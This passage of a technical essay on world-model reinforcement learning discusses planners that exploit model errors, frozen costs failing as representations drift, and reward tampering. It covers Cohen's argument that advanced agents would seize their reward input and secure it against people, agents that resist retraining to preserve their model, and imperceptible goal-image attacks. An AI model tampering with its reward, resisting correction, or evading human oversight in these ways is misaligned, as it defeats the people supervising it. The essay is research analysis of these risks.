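where Q is the move's estimated value, π is the probability that the learned policy gives it, and c is about 1.25. Suppose the search has made 16 visits and has tried each of two moves three times. The familiar move has Q = 0.5 and π = 0.8, so its score is 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.8 × 4/4 = 1.5. The model overrates a strange move at Q = 0.7, but with π = 0.02 its score is only about 0.73. If the policy gave four possible moves equal probabilities of 0.25, the scores would be 0.81 and 1.01, and the search would follow the strange move.

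He and colleagues replaced the learned policy's probabilities with equal ones in their agents' search, and removed the value network so that the search relied on the learned model alone. With equal probabilities, search in the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and did much worse in Cart Pole than search with the true rules. When the learned policy guided the search, the search did better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. In Cart Pole, the guided search also visited sequences on which the model made smaller errors. They conclude that the policy both speeds up the search and steers it towards places where the model is accurate.

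The measure counts all errors, not just underestimated costs or overestimated rewards, so it doesn't show directly that the search favours errors that make plans look better than they are. The evidence that the errors mislead the search is that unguided search fails. The tests also cover only three environments, all deterministic.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero with a decoder to see what its hidden states predict. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards followed the real ones over long sequences, with some blurred or misplaced stones. In three Atari games, the decoded images matched the real ones for only about five steps, which is as far as the model is unrolled in training. MuZero still played well because its planning corrected many of the errors, but very large search trees made it play worse.

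Agents that combine search with a learned value function can perform poorly even when their dynamics model is accurate. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) added search to MR.Q, an agent that normally acts directly from its policy, and its performance dropped. The same kind of search helped TD-MPC2, a similar agent whose forecasts were about as accurate. Chang and colleagues attribute the drop to the value function. Search collects the data, but the value function learns the value of what the policy would do, so search can consider actions that the value function never trained on. The value function tends to overestimate some of these, and the search picks them.

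Their remedy is to train several value functions and use the lowest estimate. If two of them value an unfamiliar push at 9 and 3 and a familiar one at 5 and 5, the unfamiliar push has the higher average but the familiar one has the higher minimum. With this change, their agent improved on leading model-based and model-free methods across more than 50 tasks. Acting in the real environment had evidently not been enough to correct the unmodified agent's overestimates.

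Chang and colleagues also describe a limit to search that does not depend on model errors. If only one of 10 actions is right at each step, a planner that draws 1,000 random sequences has a 63 per cent chance of finding the right sequence of three actions, but only about one chance in ten million of finding the right sequence of ten.

None of these experiments measures adversarial plans in Dreamer, which doesn't search when it acts. Lee and colleagues' Crafter results are the closest case, since the reward head predicted rewards that didn't exist and the policy pursued them. Dreamer 4 learns entirely from recordings, so in this respect it is like the planners whose models are frozen.

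### A test that lets the model learn from its failures

The missing experiment is to run Tian and colleagues' test on an agent during its training. After each stage, researchers would search the current model with budgets from a few hundred candidates to perhaps a million and execute the plan after every round. They would then add the failed plans, with their real outcomes, to the training data and repeat the search on the retrained model.

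A planner that uses the simulator's true dynamics should be tested in the same way. It can't exploit prediction errors, so the problems it solves with weaker optimisation but fails with stronger optimisation would show how many losses are due to chance or the latent distance. The tasks would need checked labels, which Wall lacked, and some should allow mistakes that replanning can't undo.

If retraining on data from the agent's own actions cut the share of lost problems to that of a planner using the true dynamics, and the share stayed there as the search grew, adversarial plans would be due to missing data that the agent can collect by acting. If each retrained model instead had new errors that a larger search could find just as easily, designers would have to restrict the search, for instance by keeping it near a learned policy, and accept that the agent will miss good plans that nobody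 has tried.

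## Does an objective keep its meaning when the representation changes?

Retraining an agent on its failed plans would improve its forecasts. If retraining also updates the encoder, it would change the latent states, and an objective defined on the old states would have to score the new ones.

### A cost that ends up measuring the arm

Suppose a latent state has two numbers. The first is the block's distance from the corner. The second is the arm's position, negative to the left of the table's middle and positive to the right. A designer freezes a cost function that returns the first number, so a scene with the latent state (2, 0) has a cost of 2.

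The agent then trains its encoder further, and this happens to rotate the latent space by 90 degrees, so every (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The same scene now has the latent state (0, 2) and a cost of 0, although the block hasn't moved. A scene with the block in the corner and the arm two units to the left used to have the latent state (0, −2) and a cost of 0. It now has the latent state (2, 0) and a cost of 2. The cost function has not changed, but it now measures the arm's position, so a planner that minimises it will move the arm as far right as it can and ignore the block.

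Training a joint-embedding model doesn't prevent this, because the loss is the same for every rotation of the space, as long as the predictor rotates with the encoder. A sudden 90-degree rotation is an exaggeration, since training changes the codes gradually, but no term in the loss returns them to their earlier orientation.

A goal image avoids the problem if the agent encodes it again after the representation changes. If the photograph's latent state is originally (0, 1), its squared distance from the scene at (2, 0) is 4 + 1 = 5. After the rotation, the photograph is at (−1, 0) and the scene is at (0, 2), and the squared distance is still 5. If the agent had stored the old embedding (0, 1) instead of the photograph, the squared distance to that embedding would be 1 from the scene and 2 from the situation shown in the photograph, so the planner would rank an undelivered block above the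 goal.

Encoding the goal photograph again after retraining corrects for rotations of the latent space but not for stretching. Suppose the goal is at (0, 0), the first coordinate encodes the block's position and the second the arm's, and the cost is squared distance. A plan that leaves the block one unit away costs 1, and a plan that leaves the arm two units away costs 4, so the planner chooses the first. If retraining triples the scale of the first coordinate, the costs become 9 and 4, and the planner chooses the second.

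| Objective | What the agent keeps | After a rotation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward head trained with the encoder | Recorded images and rewards | Learns to read the new codes | Needs old recordings |
| Goal image encoded afresh | The photograph | Distances stay the same | Stretching changes distances |
| Stored goal embedding | Old codes | Wrong distances | Nothing corrects it |
| Any cost on a frozen encoder | The encoder | No rotation can occur | Encoder can't learn new distinctions |
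| Fixed cost on a learning encoder | The cost function | Measures something else | Nothing corrects it |

### LeCun's puzzle

LeCun's design for autonomous machines falls in the last row of the table. Learning can't change its intrinsic cost, but the perception module and world model that supply the latent states keep learning. The discussion of Byrnes's criticism raised the puzzle of how a fixed function can keep working when the encoding of its inputs changes.

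Some drives could use a sensor reading instead. A force gauge in the arm's wrist measures an overload in newtons, regardless of how the encoder changes. But a planner must also score states it has only predicted, and the gauge can't measure the force of a push that hasn't happened. The agent therefore needs a network that predicts the gauge's reading from the latent state, and this network has to keep learning as the codes change. Such a network is a Dreamer reward head whose rewards come from a built-in gauge. Some drives, such as a dislike of human pain, have no gauge to predict.

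Engineers could also freeze the part of the encoder that feeds the cost and let the higher levels learn. The cost could then depend only on what the frozen part represents. Leventov suggests very slow learning at the higher levels, which would spread the drift over years, but someone would still have to update the cost. The remaining option is to translate the cost into the new codes.

### De Blanc's translation between models

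*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gave the translation problem its name. It considers an agent that replaces its model of the world. In de Blanc's example, the agent's first model is based on classical physics, and its goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. A quantum model that replaces the classical one may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, in which case the goal would no longer refer to anything in the model. Hibbard's agent would match its specification to the new model from scratch, whereas de Blanc carries the old utility function across.

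The method assumes that the old and new models each have a finite number of hidden states. In each model, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states under action x, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The method looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a map φ⁻¹ in the other direction, which need not be an exact inverse. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states, weighted by the probabilities φ gives them.

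A good pair of maps lets each model stand in for the other. To predict what an action does in the new model, one can translate the state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. De Blanc chooses the maps that minimise the total mismatch:

Σ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The sums run over the actions, and D adds up the KL divergences for all the states. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each of the two sensor terms, which the sizes of the matrices don't allow. This version follows his description in words.)

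He tested the method on a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand in the rightmost one. It can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Then it learns the corridor has five cells. A computer search for the best maps matched the new ends to the old ends, the new second cell to the old second, and the new fourth cell to the old third. It mapped the new middle cell to the old second and third cells with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, as one would hope.

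The fit can't be perfect, because moving right from the second cell leads to the third cell in the new model, while going through the old model leads to the third cell with a probability of about 0.28 and to the fourth with a probability of about 0.72. This difference adds ln(1/0.283), or about 1.26 nats, to the mismatch.

The goal in this example is easy because the agent can see when it is at the right end. If the original goal had been to stand in the second of the four cells, the same map would give utilities of 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0. The middle cell would be worth about half as much as the goal only because this split minimises the mismatch. De Blanc's search also found several local optima, and he reports the best of ten runs. Another local optimum could give the agent a different goal. He calls the method ad hoc and says it is not tractable for large models. The method also doesn't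 cover continuous models, new sensors or time steps of different lengths.

The method also uses only the models' structure, since de Blanc requires that the labels of the states make no difference. Suppose both models of the block with felt on one side have a state for felt down and a state for felt up, and that these two states give the same sensor readings and respond the same way to every push. A map that matches felt down to felt down has the same mismatch as a map that swaps the two. If the goal is to have the felt down, the method has an even chance of reversing it.

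An agent with neural networks has an advantage here because it can pass a stored image through both the old encoder and the new one, which gives it two codes for the same scene. With enough pairs, it can fit a map from new codes to old ones and apply the frozen cost to the mapped state. In the rotated example, two scenes would be enough to recover the rotation, and the felt would cause no trouble if some of the stored images showed it. The map could still fail for scenes unlike the stored ones, and it can't restore information that the new encoder drops. None of the experiments below tests such a map.

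### Stale states in storage

The best-established evidence of drift comes from replay buffers, where agents store experience to learn from later. An agent with memory often stores its internal state along with the images, so that training can start in the middle of an episode. By the time the agent replays the episode, its network has changed, so the stored state comes from an earlier version of the network.

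*Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Kapturowski et al., 2019) studies how the lag between the network that stored a state and the network being trained causes representational drift and stale states, and uses experiments to derive a better training strategy. Part of the strategy is a burn-in, in which the current network first processes the beginning of the stored sequence to rebuild its state. The resulting agent, R2D2, quadrupled the previous best result on Atari and was the first to exceed human performance in 52 of the 57 games, though its designers also worked on problems other than drift. DreamerV3 also stores latent states in its buffer, and it overwrites them with fresh ones each time it trains on a sequence.

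Drift can matter even between two snapshots from the same training run. *Checkpoint Reload Explains Most of the Measured State Gap* (2026) examines World Machine, a method that stores one state per training sequence in a table and rewrites the table after each pass through the data. When training ends early, the software reloads the weights from a different point in training, so the table no longer matches them. In two reproductions, this reload accounted for most of the gap between the stored states and those the model computed itself. Anyone measuring drift therefore has to check which weights produced the stored states.

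These results concern an agent's memory, which it can rebuild from the images. They don't show what happens to an objective.

### A reward head that keeps up

The closest measurement of an objective under drift comes from a single-author study with a small agent. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) trained a DreamerV3 agent on four gridworld tasks in sequence, such as finding a key to open a door or crossing a room with lava. The agent acted only in the current task, but its world model kept training on all its earlier experience, which stayed in the buffer. Most experiments had three runs.

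After the four tasks, Nijjer tested whether the reward head still recognised success in the task that the agent always forgot. Nijjer subtracted the head's average prediction at steps that hadn't earned a reward from its average prediction at steps that had. In the three runs, this difference was 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01 times its value when the agent had just learned the task. The head also predicted no false rewards on failed episodes from the agent's deteriorated policy. These results contradicted Nijjer's prediction, written down beforehand, that the reward head would forget selectively.

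The latent states had changed in the meantime. Nijjer encoded the old tasks' images with the new encoder and measured how strongly the old preferences between actions still held. The preference margin was 4.5 and 2.7 for two stable tasks and −0.25 for the forgotten one. Nijjer concludes that heads trained along with the world model adapt as the latent states drift, while frozen heads degrade.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is mixed. In one experiment, Nijjer froze the policy once it had mastered a task and kept training the world model. The policy's score on that task fell to 0.0, 0.0 and 0.07. This result is relevant to frozen costs because a frozen policy and a frozen cost are both fixed functions of a changing latent state. But Nijjer says elsewhere that this test used no replay, so the world model was probably losing the old task altogether, not just encoding it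 differently.

Another experiment stored a frozen copy of the policy for each task and used a router to choose among them. With the correct copy, all five runs passed all four tasks. On the hardest task, the frozen copy averaged 0.62, just above the pass mark of 0.6, while the ordinary policy had fallen to about 0.37. If the world model kept learning after Nijjer stored the copies, as the set-up implies, replay kept the latent space stable enough for a frozen copy to remain usable. With replay, the latent space may therefore drift much less than the scores near zero suggest, at least in gridworlds.

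Even a reward head that keeps its meaning doesn't guarantee that the policy will learn the behaviour it rewards. Nijjer froze the world model after the four tasks and retrained only the policy on imagined play. In all three runs, ordinary reinforcement learning failed to recover the lost skill, but copying the imagined attempts that the same frozen heads scored highest recovered it.

Those heads were unreliable in one case, imagined steps after an episode had ended. Recordings don't cover these steps because real episodes stop there. On a short task with lava, 99.7 per cent of the imagined attempts ended before the 15 imagined steps were over, but the scoring rule kept adding up values afterwards. As a result, in 10 to 38 per cent of the attempts that the policy copied, the agent had walked into the lava. Training a head with the encoder thus preserves its meaning only in situations that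 the recordings cover.

### Updating a robot after deployment

A robot in space may have no reward signal, because nobody can measure from outside whether it is doing well. In *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots*, Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez (2026) trained DreamerV3 agents in simulation and then damaged the simulated robots. They locked one wheel of a rover, disabled three of a spacecraft's twelve thrusters and bent a robot arm's screwdriver by 15 degrees. Each agent then had 60 minutes to adapt without rewards. The researchers froze the encoder, decoder and reward head, trained only the parts of the world model that predict how the latent state changes, and retrained the policy in imagination.

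The original policies failed after the damage. The adapting agents quickly recovered part of their performance but then became erratic and got worse, especially with the spacecraft and the screwdriver. An agent that received the true rewards recovered nearly to the level of one retrained from scratch.

Orsula and colleagues suggest that the latent states drifted away from those the reward head was trained on. This is plausible even though the encoder was frozen, because the latent state could still change. The network that updates its memory part, hₜ, kept training, and both the encoder and the reward head take hₜ as input.

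But they didn't measure the drift. The policy trained 2,048 times for each real step, so it may instead have learned to exploit errors in the updated dynamics. The better result with true rewards fits both explanations. Since the simulator provides the true rewards, comparing them with the frozen head's predictions over the 60 minutes would have distinguished the two explanations. If the head's predictions were wrong for states the robot reached, drift would be the likely cause.

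### Carrying a reward head to another task

Transfer experiments test whether old weights help an agent learn a new task, which is a different question from whether an objective keeps its meaning. Sasso, Sabatelli and Wiering (2021), in *Fractional Transfer Learning for Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Dreamer on two to four control tasks at once and then moved it to another task. They transferred most of the network in full. For the last layers of the reward head and value network, they added 0.2 times the old weights to randomly initialised ones. For example, an old weight of 2 and a random weight of 0.1 would give a starting weight of 0.1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.5.

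With three source tasks, the transferred agent had an average return of 5,538 on Hopper, a one-legged robot, compared with 1,340 for an agent that learned from scratch. The standard deviation of 4,720 makes the size of the gain very uncertain. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the transferred agent did worse, at 1,052 compared with 1,589. Sasso and colleagues argue against transferring the last layer in full, because reward functions differ between tasks and the agent would have to unlearn the old one.

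The new task's rewards corrected the transferred head throughout, so the experiment can't show whether a head keeps its old objective. It does show that old reward weights can be a useful starting point, but can hinder learning if the new task is too different.

### The price of freezing everything

Freezing the whole world model keeps its representation from drifting. *Dream to Remember* (2026) does this for a robot that learns one task after another. A small module steers a general-purpose robot policy. While the module learns a new task, it also practises the old ones inside the frozen world model, where a penalty keeps it close to its earlier behaviour. The practice situations therefore don't drift, however many tasks the robot learns.

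A frozen model also stops improving. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) reports that, on a box-pushing puzzle and a navigation task, the policy improved more when the world model kept learning alongside it than when the world model was frozen after its initial training. The paper's explanation is that a better policy reaches situations that the original data didn't cover. In a single run, Nijjer found that an agent whose world model was frozen after one task never learned the next, because the model could simulate only the old one.

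*Before We Adapt* (2026) finds that world models can transfer learned knowledge poorly when the physical context changes, because their representations are sensitive to it. Even a fixed encoder may therefore give the same arrangement of objects different codes in different conditions. It is still unclear whether the encoder, predictor, memory or planner contributes most to the problem.

Recorded experience can also go out of date. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies when robots should discard old experience as their motors weaken or their loads change. Re-encoding old images corrects for a changed encoder, but the recorded effects of old actions still won't match the changed motors. This problem calls for discarding old experience, whereas a changed encoder calls for keeping it, since Nijjer's reward head kept its meaning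 in an agent that never discarded anything. An agent could perhaps train its predictor only on recent experience and its reward head on all its experience.

### Following a frozen cost through training

Studies have therefore measured drift in latent states, but its effect on a frozen cost is still mostly argued rather than measured. The closest evidence comes from Nijjer's frozen policies. Orsula and colleagues' results with a frozen reward head are consistent with the concern but don't confirm it. Neither study tracked a fixed cost on known situations while the encoder trained.

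The experiment would require few resources. In a simulator, researchers would pick a thousand scenes, record the true state of each, and train a cost function that ranks them, for example by the block's distance from the corner. They would freeze the cost function, keep training the encoder, and regularly re-encode the same images to check whether the ranking stays the same. One group of agents would train on more of the same data, another on new tasks with the old recordings, and a third on new tasks without them.

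At each stage, researchers should also train a new cost on the current codes. If the frozen cost fails and the new one works, the codes still contain the information in a different form, and a fitted map from new codes to old ones should repair the frozen cost. If both fail, the encoder has lost the information, and no map can recover it. If the frozen cost kept its ranking throughout, even on new tasks, that would settle the question about LeCun's design more convincingly than argument could.

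The ranking would have to hold for more than randomly chosen scenes, because a small drift in the representation may hardly affect the average scene but still create a few states to which the frozen cost function assigns far too low a cost. To look for such errors, a planner could search for low-cost states at each stage, and the simulator could check them.

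## Is the objective tied to the world or to the agent's observations?

When a frozen cost function is tested in a simulator, every image shows a scene that exists in the simulator. A real robot arm could instead hold a photograph of the delivered block up to the camera, and a cost function that makes no errors on real scenes may still assign that image the same low cost as a finished job. The objective is then tied to the camera image, and moving the block is only the usual way to produce that image.

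### Four things a utility can be about

The post *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* draws a boundary between agent and environment and sorts objectives by what they assign utility to. A machine that maximises the number of paperclips in the universe values states of the environment. A bot that cares only about being happy values its own internal states. A game-playing agent that wants to see a high score on its screen values observations, and a bot that only wants to twitch values an action.

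In the block task, an environment-based objective assigns a utility of 1 when the block is in the corner. An observation-based objective assigns it when the camera image shows the block there, and an internal one when the latent state is close to the goal embedding. All three favor the same actions as long as the image matches the table and the latent state matches the image. The post notes that in many toy problems each environment state has its own distinct observation, so an agent there could have either an environment-based or an observation-based objective. Push-T is close to this case because its camera shows the whole canvas and the pusher can't cover the lens, so a planner's success rate there can't show which type of objective it has.

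Every latent objective is formally a function of the agent's internal state, so it is more useful to ask what its value tracks when the table, the image and the latent state no longer correspond. If the encoder reads one image at a time, two situations that produce the same image are equally far from a goal embedding, whatever is on the table. Dreamer's latent state also depends on earlier images and actions, so it can differ between two identical images if one appeared after a push and the other after the arm held up a photograph.

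| Latent objective | Type in practice | What its value follows | How the arm could score without delivering the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward head trained on a corner sensor | Observation-based | The sensor's recorded signal | Press the sensor with the gripper |
| Distance to a goal image | Observation-based | The camera image | Hold up the photograph |
| Curiosity, information gain, empowerment | Internal | The agent's own model | Delivering the block was never the goal |
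| Frozen cost or guardrail | Internal, meant to be environment-based | A readout trained on past scenes | Reach a scene that the readout misjudges |
| Hibbard's model-based utility | Environment-based, if the model is right | A variable in the inferred program | Exploit a match with the wrong variable |

### Two explanations of the same rewards

Suppose the arm has recorded 10,000 steps. The corner sensor gave a reward of 1 at 300 of them, and the block lay on the sensor each time. One hypothesis is that the reward is 1 when the block is in the corner. Another is that the reward is 1 when the memory register that stores the sensor's signal reads high. Both predict all 10,000 rewards correctly. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave the data, so starting weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would still be 0.9 and 0.1 after ten million steps of the same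 kind.

The two hypotheses make different predictions only when the register's value doesn't match the state of the block. If the gripper presses the sensor, the block hypothesis predicts a reward of 0 and the register hypothesis predicts 1. The arm receives 1, because its reward is whatever the register holds. Such a test can therefore only provide evidence against the block hypothesis, even though that is the one the designer intended.

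A reward head is a single function of the latent state, and the camera doesn't show the register. The head can therefore represent the register hypothesis only through things the camera does show, such as a block or a gripper on the sensor. If no recording shows a gripper there, the data don't determine the head's output for that scene. It could be 0.02 or 0.9, depending on the network's starting weights and on how closely the scene's codes resemble those of a delivered block. Until such a scene arises, there may be no fact about which hypothesis the head represents. Once the arm presses the sensor by accident, the recorded reward of 1 settles the question in favour of the register.

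### The argument that advanced agents would intervene

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne turned this ambiguity into an argument about very capable agents in their 2022 paper *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. Cohen explains it in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Under the "distal" model, the reward is the number on the box. Under the "proximal" model, it is the number the camera sees. Past data fit both. His argument makes five assumptions:

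1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start out regarding the distal model as vastly more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Testing the two models is cheap.
5. The agent is able to overcome people's efforts to stop it.

Given the first four, the agent might hold a piece of paper with another number between the box and the camera. Its reward matches the number on the paper, so it drops the distal model and pursues the number the camera sees. Given the fifth, the best long-term plan is to secure the camera against any interference, including from people. Cohen expects such an agent to keep using resources on this even when the remaining risk is one in a million, because reducing the risk further still increases expected reward. In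 an article for The Decoder, he and his co-authors write that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

The arm's version of the experiment shows how strongly the result depends on the planning horizon. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step on average. Pressing the sensor earns 1 per step if the register hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false, and one press is enough to find out. Let p be the weight of the register hypothesis. Over 100 steps, honest work earns 60. An arm that tests the sensor first and then does whatever works best expects

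100p + 59.4(1 − p),

which exceeds 60 once p is above about 1.5 per cent. Over 5 steps, the corresponding threshold is 23 per cent. Cohen makes the same point without the numbers, and lists agents that plan only a short way ahead among the designs that could avoid the problem.

### Replies, and how they apply to world models

Cohen describes a case in which the third assumption fails. For a chess program, "I am rewarded when I win" is a far simpler model than one that includes a planet, a computer and a process that evaluates the game, so the program would never use a move to test the second model. The same applies to MuZero's Go agent. It applies less to a robot, because the robot's world model may have to represent cameras and sensors anyway, and the proximal model then adds little complexity.

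An interviewer suggested showing the agent some false readings and telling it that they don't count. Cohen answers that the proximal model can be revised to fit the correction. If a button marks false readings, the model becomes "the number the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button". This makes the proximal model longer while the distal one stays the same, and Cohen would like researchers to study whether enough such corrections could lead the agent to favor the distal model. The suggestion looks better for today's reward heads than he allows. A head trained on examples of a gripper on the sensor, labeled with a reward of 0, will learn to predict 0 there, because it fits the labels without modeling the reasons for them. Its training doesn't determine what it will predict for tricks missing from the examples.

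The objection Cohen discusses at most length comes from Alex Turner's post *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner argues that reward selects which behaviours training strengthens, and that a trained agent doesn't have to want reward, just as a dog bred for good behaviour doesn't have to know about the breeding. Cohen answers that an agent that must find out what to do in new situations has to treat some observation as evidence about its goal, and that it can interfere with this observation, whatever the observation is called. He also finds it implausible that an agent could maximise reward much better than any person without trying to.

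How far Turner's objection applies to world-model agents depends on their design. MuZero's search adds up predicted rewards and estimated values each time it chooses a move, so it directly optimises predicted reward. A Dreamer policy is close to Turner's description, because imagined rewards shape it during training but it computes no reward when it acts. If a state with the gripper on the sensor became available, MuZero's search could choose it at once, whereas Dreamer's policy would usually have to practise reaching it in imagination first.

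The interviewers also asked about evolution, which selected people for reproductive fitness without making them care about it directly. Cohen replied that evolution is slow and crude, and that better learning algorithms will much more quickly discard policies that don't maximise reward. This is a forecast that no experiment with current agents can confirm. Dreamer and MuZero don't form hypotheses about where their reward comes from or plan tests of them, so his first two assumptions don't hold for either, but the ambiguity in the data doesn't depend on those assumptions.

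### When training fits more than one goal

The same ambiguity can arise between two features of the world, with no register involved. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a platform game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agents still ran to the end and often ignored it. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training. The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong target. They distinguished it from capability misgeneralisation, in which the agent fails to achieve its target.

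Cohen regards goal misgeneralisation as a failure to keep both hypotheses about the goal open. In a level where the coin had been moved, a rational agent would try the likelier goal, see whether it was rewarded, and adjust. He expects this failure to limit how capable an agent can become. The argument is weaker for agents that no longer receive rewards after training, such as a Dreamer 4 agent that learns only from recordings, because even a rational agent can't check its guess without rewards.

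Later studies of planning agents have looked mostly at related failures. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that plan towards intermediate targets they generate themselves. Some of these targets are impossible to reach, so the paper proposes training an estimator that judges feasibility and can reject them. It relates this to both of Langosco's categories, because judging a target includes judging whether the agent can reach it. *AnyGoal* (2026) tests world models on new goals. A model trained on Push-T did poorly on Avoid-T, a variant that needs only familiar movements. The individual states and actions in Avoid-T all lie within the training data, but their combinations are rare in the expert recordings. Because the researcher supplies the goal, the result is evidence of poor prediction and planning and doesn't show that the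 model learned a wrong goal.

Repeating the original experiment with a world-model agent that has a reward head would be more informative, because researchers could examine its reward predictions separately from its policy. They could train a Dreamer agent on levels with the coin at the end, then encode images of levels with the coin elsewhere and check the head's predictions at the coin and at the end wall. If the head predicts a reward at the wall, it has learned the wrong goal. If it predicts a reward only at the coin and the agent runs past the coin anyway, the fault is in the policy.

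### Rewards computed on beliefs

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, ask when an agent would have a reason to interfere with its reward. They say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises the reward it observes. An agent can tamper by changing the reward function itself, for example by rewriting the program that computes it. It can also feed the function false inputs, like a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver and stops driving because it appears to have arrived.

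A photograph in front of the camera counts as false input under their definition, although the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. The photograph changes the relation between the image and the task-relevant features beyond the range that the designer intended. Turning the camera also changes that relation, but within the intended range.

Their remedy for tampering with the reward function is to change what the agent maximises:

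- standard agent: the expected sum of the future rewards Rᵢ
- current-function agent: the expected sum of R(Sᵢ; θ), where θ is the reward function in force now

The second agent predicts states and scores them with its current function, so it gains nothing by replacing that function with one that always returns the maximum. A planner that minimises a frozen latent cost already works this way. Dreamer, however, works like the standard agent, because its reward head learns to predict whatever reward the agent receives.

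False inputs need a different remedy. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a gridworld in which the agent earns reward for diamonds that it sees in a goal area. It sees only four tiles at a time, and by visiting a certain tile it can add a fake diamond to its view. It earns the most by covering all four tiles with fakes and walking to the goal area. The incentive to do this is weaker when the agent and the reward function share the same observation, because the fakes also block the agent's own view, and stronger when they use different ones. The corner sensor is separate from the camera, so the arm can fool the sensor and still see clearly.

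They then analyse Hibbard's proposal, which they call belief-based rewards. The reward is a function of the agent's belief state, R(Bₜ), which can be a distribution over hidden states or the internal state of a recurrent network like MuZero's. In the gridworld, the agent first sees the real diamonds clearly, and it can remove the fakes again. Keeping track of the real diamonds helps to predict later observations, so training a model on prediction encourages it to represent them. A taped picture doesn't change the belief about the real diamonds, so it earns no reward. If the fakes were permanent, no later observation would reveal the real diamonds, and training on prediction would no longer encourage the model to keep track of them.

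Belief-based rewards give the agent a new way to corrupt its reward, by changing how its model represents beliefs. Like a frozen cost, these rewards can fail when the representation drifts, but here the agent can also cause the change on purpose. Suppose one version of the model represents 90 per cent confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.1, 0.9), another version represents the same confidence as (0.9, 0.1), and the reward function returns the first number. Replacing the first version with the second raises the reward from 0.1 to 0.9.

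Whether the agent has a motive to influence its model depends on how it plans. An agent that expects its later self to act on a changed model has a reason to preserve the present one, which could mean resisting further training. Everitt and colleagues add that it could accept a model update that came with a matching update to the reward function. An agent that plans as though it will use its present model to choose all its later actions has no reason to influence the model. Both results assume a fixed reward function and a model that affects the world only through the agent's actions.

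By default, latent planners score every forecast with their current networks. The cross-entropy method, for example, does this and never simulates its own training, so it doesn't plan to corrupt those networks. They can still be corrupted without a plan if the encoder keeps learning, as with Mantiuk and colleagues' novelty agent.

Everitt and colleagues state that belief-based rewards remove a motive to tamper with inputs, but solve the input problem only if the reward function interprets belief states accurately. Otherwise the agent can enter states that the function misinterprets, which is again model exploitation. Everitt and colleagues ran no experiments, and named tests in environments that permit tampering as a next step.

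### A photograph as the whole standard of success

An agent given a goal image has no reward channel to tamper with, but its predictor learns to forecast the codes of future images. In the earlier planning cycle, the goal embedding was (3, 1) and the best push had a forecast of (2.9, 1), for a cost of 0.01. If the arm lifts photographs in some of the recordings, the predictor can also forecast the result of lifting this photograph, perhaps exactly (3, 1), for a cost of 0. The planner then lifts the photograph because that plan has the lower cost. Since the forecast is accurate, better training data, an ensemble or a check of the actions against the forecast would not rule out this plan. Current benchmarks never include such an option.

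An attacker can also change how the encoder represents a goal image. Bhosikar and colleagues altered goal images too slightly for a person to notice, without changing LeWorldModel or its planner. On Push-T, the success rate fell from 87 to 32 per cent across 300 trials. Random noise twice as large did not lower it. The table gives success rates in per cent for all four of LeWorldModel's benchmarks.

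| Task | Original goal image | Altered goal image | Random noise, twice the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 87.0 | 32.3 | 87.7 |
| Two-Room | 86.0 | 38.4 | 87.2 |
| Reacher | 61.2 | 29.6 | 60.4 |
| Cube | 70.0 | 53.6 | 70.8 |

Performance on Cube fell least because the cube already lay within the tolerance at the start of 73 per cent of trials. On Push-T, with a somewhat larger alteration, the block ended nearer to a false target than to the true one in 65 per cent of trials. The planner still searched competently, but for a different goal from the one a person sees in the picture.

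LeWorldModel's only built-in check is a surprise score, the gap between the latent state it predicted and the one it then observed. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the score flagged every clip in which a single live camera image had been tampered with, but only about half of the clips in which all the images had. It can't flag an altered goal image, because the predictor never forecasts the goal. Bhosikar and colleagues suggest comparing the goal image with the first camera image as a possible defence, but didn't test any defences. Their experiments assumed an attacker with access to the encoder's weights and the image files, so they don't show that a printed photograph in a real room would have the same effect.

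### What Hibbard's claim is worth for learned encoders

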